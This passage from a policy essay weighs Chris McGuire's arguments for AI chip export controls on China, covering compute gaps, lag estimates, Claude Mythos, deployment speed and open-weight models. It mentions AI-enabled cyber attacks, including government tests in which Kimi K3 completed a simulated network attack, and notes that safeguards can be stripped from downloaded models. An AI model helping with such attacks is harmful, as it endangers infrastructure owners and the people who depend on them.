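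Legal sales could have the opposite effect. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the chips would provide more than three times the processing power of Huawei's estimated 2026 output and would roughly double ChinaTalk's total for China. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest operating when he wrote. McGuire assumed the 3 million sales, and the H200 orders still faced regulatory uncertainty when ChinaTalk made its count. But he seems right that a decision in Washington could change China's position faster than Huawei could by increasing its own output.

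### Enough chips for one developer

CSIS objects to comparing national totals, because China might need only enough chips for one developer to match the leading American labs. It estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. But it thought China could already assemble 100,000 chips in one place, as many as the largest American training runs then used, and perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 later.

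In theory, China could plausibly compete by concentrating its chips. Huawei's estimated output for 2026, put in a single data centre, would provide more than three-quarters of the compute of Colossus 2. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire said China could potentially support one real competitor if it concentrated its chips and sold none abroad, though he considered those assumptions generous.

So far, China has spread its chips more widely. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had used 11 percent of the 910Cs sold, and found two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for the next building at Horinger, a gigawatt would power roughly 550,000 of these chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so a gigawatt cluster would take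 more than a year's supply at that rate. It would have about a quarter of the compute of today's Colossus 2.

Concentrating chips also leaves fewer for everyone else, including the users of the finished model. And CSIS expects the strategy to fail in the long run if training one frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030. Its argument is a good reason to doubt that a large national lead is decisive now, but it doesn't contradict McGuire's claim that a chip shortage hurts more over time.

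### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips expands Huawei's market and encourages China to invest in its own chips. It recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken that incentive.

Some later developments fit this argument. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, reported that its new chip beat the H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Software could improve too, because Chinese labs that have to use Huawei's chips find faults that its engineers can fix. Much still needs fixing, since DeepSeek reportedly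 tried to train a model on Ascend chips and had to go back to Nvidia even with help from Huawei's engineers.

China was trying to make its own AI chips well before October 2022, and its 2017 national AI plan named hardware as a weakness. McGuire points out that as early as 2019, when TSMC could still make its chips, Huawei could design one with better specifications than Nvidia's leading model. Huawei later lost access to advanced manufacturing, and having more customers can't quickly make up for that.

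The Brookings remedy also works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips. Beijing has refused imports of the H20, and McGuire thinks this is almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If Beijing was instead protecting Huawei's market, offering more American chips would do little to discourage Chinese investment. Controls have probably increased China's effort, but there is little sign that this can close the gap this decade.

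### Converting the compute gap into time

An illustrative calculation turns the compute gap into time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. At McGuire's growth rate of 4.2 times a year, a 25-fold deficit equals

$$\frac{\ln 25}{\ln 4.2} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}$$

of growth. Most estimates of the model gap are between four and eight months.

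Part of the difference comes from comparing annual production instead of the compute each side can use. By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world has about six times as much usable compute as China. Better methods and distillation shorten the lag further. The table uses the same illustrative assumption as before, that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year.

| Comparison | Ratio | Lag from compute growth alone | Lag with better methods |
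|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25 | 27 months | 15 months |
| Compute available to the rest of the world and to China | 6 | 15 months | 9 months |
| The same, if China lost all its rented chips to others | 10 | 19 months | 11 months |

A nine-month lag is close to the observed gap. Some of the remaining difference could be because a Chinese developer can put a larger share of its chips into one training run, while American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. American labs also don't have all of the compute outside China.

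The last row of the table shows that, under these assumptions, losing every rented chip would set China back by only about two more months at first. This casts some doubt on McGuire's prediction that closing the loopholes would create a lead of "years, not months". For the lead to reach years, the ratio would have to keep widening for some time, or Chinese developers would also have to lose access to better methods.

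## What he thinks is at stake, with or without AGI

McGuire's fourth premise is that a lead of a few months over China makes a practical difference, and that a larger lead is always better than a smaller one. He says this holds whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### As large of a lead as possible

The principle comes from Jake Sullivan, who ran the National Security Council while McGuire worked there. In September 2022, weeks before the chip controls, he said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that Washington had previously used a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies (Sullivan, 2022). For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

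A sliding scale makes an older American chip safe to sell each time a new one comes out, while Sullivan's rule keeps the limit where it is. McGuire expects the gains from holding that limit to compound. In the ChinaTalk interview, he added that a fixed limit also discourages companies from exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. He said American chipmakers had a reason to do so once Washington considered allowing sales of any chip only slightly better than China's best.

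Sullivan was talking about chips. McGuire applies the principle to AI as a whole, so he also has to show that a lead in AI is worth having.

### A race without a finish line

Some supporters of the controls make a more dramatic argument, that whoever first reaches recursive self-improvement wins for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in Situational Awareness. He argues that once AI can do AI research, progress will speed up until it produces superintelligence, which will then compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if progress were very fast.

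McGuire told Mallaby (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, that the Biden administration's thinking never depended on such an "intelligence explosion". He said very powerful AI would matter more and more, whether or not it counted as AGI. He expects self-improvement to widen the gap between the two countries, and in spring 2026 he thought it was already doing so. But he expects China to keep improving too, because better American models also give Chinese developers better answers to train on.

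Distillation may limit the gap less than he suggests. It works only on models that outsiders can query, and CFR's president, Michael Froman, noted in the Froman and McGuire interview that by July 2026 the leading American companies were keeping their most advanced models from the public. A lab can use an unreleased model to build its next one without giving competitors a chance to distill it. The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If progress doubles in speed, a developer that remains six months behind is twice as far behind in capability.

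Other critics deny that the race has a finish line. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) disputes the claim that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the race in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Sullivan himself told the AI podcast host Nathan Labenz that he expected no end state in which one side simply wins, though he also said in the same interview that he wanted the United States to win the race to AGI.

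These criticisms weaken McGuire's argument less than Aschenbrenner's. McGuire's argument doesn't depend on the race ending, and he favours both safety rules and export limits that cost American companies money. But it does require AI to be very powerful and the controls to work for longer. One lab leader told Mallaby that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, because the race would then be over. If the race never ends, the United States has to stay ahead indefinitely while China builds its own chip industry. Labenz expects the controls to limit China in the short term, but he is much less sure of them if there is still no AGI in 2030. The chip forecasts that favour McGuire also mostly stop around 2030.

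### Logistics, hacking and drones

In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire named three military uses of AI. The first was logistics and decision-making, which he admitted is "kind of boring". American forces can strike anywhere in the world within 24 hours partly because they know where to position refuelling aircraft, which they learned through long experience and many drills. If AI could automate that work, a rival could gain the same skill without those years of practice.

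The second use is cyber operations, where AI could find weaknesses in a network, get past its defences and plant malware. The third is autonomous weapons, such as drones that work together after the enemy has jammed their communications. Each drone must then run an AI model on board, though the drones can rely on a data centre if communications still work. Either way, a country needs a good model and a lot of inference hardware.

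McGuire doesn't think Washington can separate military chips from civilian ones, since he regards all of a country's AI chips as one pool. If Chinese companies run their commercial services on American chips, they free Chinese chips for the armed forces.

A lead matters more in some of these uses than in others. In *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, Lindsay asked whether China might need only a good enough system, for example to locate American submarines or break into American networks. McGuire replied that contests between AI systems may work differently, because there is "a real chance that the better system will just win". A much better cyber system might dominate the other side's, and smarter drones might defeat drones with similar hardware.

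The British and American government tests of Kimi K3 give this some support. K3 never gained full control of the browser software, while the best models did in about half the cases. So a model that is months behind can fail at a hard enough task that the best models can complete.

But K3 did complete a whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once with probability

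$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Many real targets are also easier to attack than a rival AI system. A hospital with outdated software doesn't benefit from the best American model until somebody uses it to repair the hospital's systems. McGuire's claim is most convincing when both sides have deployed their best AI against each other. It is less convincing for logistics, where competent planning software gives China most of the benefit.

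### After Claude Mythos

In 2025 McGuire usually described these stakes as possibilities. He titled his contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* "The Year AI Hype Becomes a Reality". In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so they could strengthen their defences.

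McGuire responded in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* (2026). He called Mythos and a forthcoming OpenAI model "the most capable cyberweapons ever built" and wrote that AI models were now the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace. A defender who gets the better model first can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. He estimated that China was about seven months behind, which gave the United States that long to secure its entire digital infrastructure. He thought tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 months or more, and that each extra month would protect "another bank, another hospital, another power grid".

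Mythos is better evidence for the part of his case that doesn't depend on AGI than anything he had cited before. It falls well short of matching people at everything, yet the White House, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve all began efforts to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. The article also gives the lead a more modest purpose, buying time for repairs. If defenders secure the most important systems first, the eighteenth month of the lead is worth less than the first. McGuire answers that defences need updating with every new model, so the work never finishes.

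His recommendations hardened along with his language. In autumn 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the United States should find ways for China to benefit from American models. He also saw an advantage in letting Chinese companies rent American computing power, since Washington could cut them off in a crisis. By April 2026 he wanted to block Chinese access to American models and to export-controlled chips in the cloud.

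In July he quoted the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, who had likened AI to "digital nuclear weapons". In his article of 5 December, McGuire wrote that the main purpose of that week's hearings on Nvidia was to learn how many chips had reached China or its shell companies, and so judge the damage to national security.

### Months of lead and months of delay

Mallaby doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much, because organisations take so long to put AI to use. A law firm, for example, has to persuade its clients to let AI work on their data, protect that data from hackers and settle a series of complicated agreements. The bank JPMorganChase says the United States is betting on the most capable models, and China on adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems.

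McGuire largely accepts the reasoning and gave Lindsay an example of his own. Suppose the United States is a year ahead in AI but takes a year to build each advance into its military systems, while China does so at once. The result is a tie. If *L* is the American lead in models, and *d* is the time each country takes to deploy a new one, then

$$\text{effective lead} = L + d_{\text{China}} - d_{\text{US}}.$$

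In his example, the US lead comes to zero months (12 + 0 − 12). With the seven-month lead he described in April, the United States would be five months behind.

He told Mallaby that no difference in deployment could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. In the same example, a lead that long would leave the United States 6 to 12 months ahead. But "no difference" is too strong, since the United States would lose the whole advantage if its military took two years longer than China's to deploy AI. McGuire says the Pentagon takes 30 years to procure nuclear delivery systems, though software should take far less. Sullivan told Labenz in mid-2025 that the United States was lagging in adopting AI for national security.

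McGuire's better reply is that the United States needs its lead in models even more if China deploys AI faster. The formula supports this, because each extra month of *L* adds a month to the effective lead however slow the Pentagon is. Cutting a month from American deployment would add just as much, and it would cost Nvidia no sales and give Beijing less reason to retaliate. Mallaby's objection is therefore a good reason to speed up adoption, but not to give up the lead.

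### Open-weight models and the nuclear bargain

Mallaby is especially concerned about open-weight models when he warns about terrorists and rogue states. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't switch it off. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access, which they could not have done with a downloaded copy.

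He proposes a bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build bombs. The United States and China would both restrict powerful open-weight models, then supply AI to other countries if they did the same. He thinks the two countries could enforce the bargain together because almost every other country depends on one of them for AI.

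McGuire agrees about the danger and says no government wants an AI model available that makes biological weapons easy to produce. But he objects to managing AI jointly, partly because he thinks Beijing sees arms control as a tool Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He also points to Chinese cyber and intelligence operations against the United States. He fears that if Washington shared its chips, China's advantages in people, data and energy could put it ahead, and the United States would then have to trust China to honor the agreement.

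He does accept narrower cooperation. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. McGuire says the country quietly worked with Moscow on them because neither side wanted a stolen or unauthorised weapon to go off. In the Financial Times, he applied the same principle to AI, arguing that Washington should maximise its lead while talking to Beijing about guardrails. He also told Mallaby that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after it was drawn up, so rivals can reach such agreements without first sharing their best technology.

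The precedent only partly supports Mallaby's plan. A lock on a warhead makes a country safer without weakening it, but a ban on powerful open-weight models would require China to give up the kind of model it makes best. Beijing would probably want something in return, and McGuire rules out the obvious offer, which is advanced chips.

Mallaby's evidence that Beijing might agree is also weak. On a visit to China, he found academics and company leaders debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions, but they don't set government policy. But the controls haven't ended all contact. Sullivan told Labenz that the Biden administration began a dialogue with China on AI risk while it was restricting chips.

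Without a treaty, McGuire would rely mainly on slowing China down, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The largest of them, such as Kimi K3, need data-centre chips, and almost all of those chips are American. In the Froman and McGuire interview, he proposed banning the use of American chips anywhere in the world to run Chinese models. That might work for a while, but he conceded to Mallaby that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and that a personal computer might eventually run a dangerous model. He said the United States had no good answer to this. A larger lead could only delay the problem, so Mallaby has the stronger argument here, even if his treaty looks unlikely.

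### What a larger lead could cost

A larger lead is better if nothing else changes, but it is harder to judge whether each extra month is worth the cost. In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) judged that the Biden administration's technology policy had extended the American lead at extremely high cost. Part of that cost was subsidies for American factories, which are separate from export controls. They considered the strategy reasonable but found too little evidence to say whether it had made the United States safer. They also recommended leaving room to ease restrictions if Beijing credibly changed its behaviour, which might not be possible under a policy of always maximising the lead.

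Safety rules raise a similar problem. In the Froman and McGuire interview, McGuire argued that a close race makes it politically hard, and perhaps unwise, for Washington to regulate AI in ways that let China catch up. He thinks a close race also tempts China to cut corners to catch up, whereas a larger lead would give the United States time to write good rules. Situational Awareness contains nearly the same argument, but Aschenbrenner says openly that the United States might have to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months to make a system safe. McGuire avoids choosing between safety and a larger lead by hoping for rules that don't hinder innovation. If safety does require a delay, Aschenbrenner's view of the lead as something to use for safety makes more sense than the rule that a larger lead is always better.

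China's retaliation is the other large drawback. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Beijing didn't retaliate directly in October 2022 and began to respond in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and American carmakers warned that they might have to shut down. He blames that spring's tariffs for this escalation, rather than the chip controls. He also thinks Washington could have hit back harder, for instance by cutting the Chinese carmaker BYD off from the advanced chips that TSMC makes for it. But he admits that the United States has been unwilling to use such measures, so having them available did little to help the carmakers.

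Labenz raised with Sullivan the possibility that restricting China's access to chips could lead to war. Before the Pacific war, the United States cut Japan off from oil, and Japan, seeing its time running out, attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Sullivan replied that he had seen no sign that Beijing felt forced into war, partly because it believed its own claims that it would soon make better chips. McGuire suspects that officials don't tell Xi Jinping how far behind Chinese chips are, and he considers that misperception useful.

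This is reassuring only while the misperception lasts. McGuire agreed with Lindsay that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes about a country's capabilities, so a lead that Beijing underestimates does little to deter it. If Beijing recognised a large and growing lead, it might be deterred, or it might act before its position got worse.

The danger would be greatest if AI threatened nuclear forces. McGuire wonders whether ballistic missile submarines will still be undetectable in 30 years, and Aschenbrenner expects that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. A Chinese government that feared losing its deterrent would have a strong reason to strike first or to put its weapons on hair-trigger alert. McGuire's preference for a larger lead seems reasonable when the lead is 18 to 24 months in systems like Mythos, because nothing he says about a lead of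 that size implies such a threat. But he has not shown that a larger lead is still better if it is large enough to put China's deterrent at risk.
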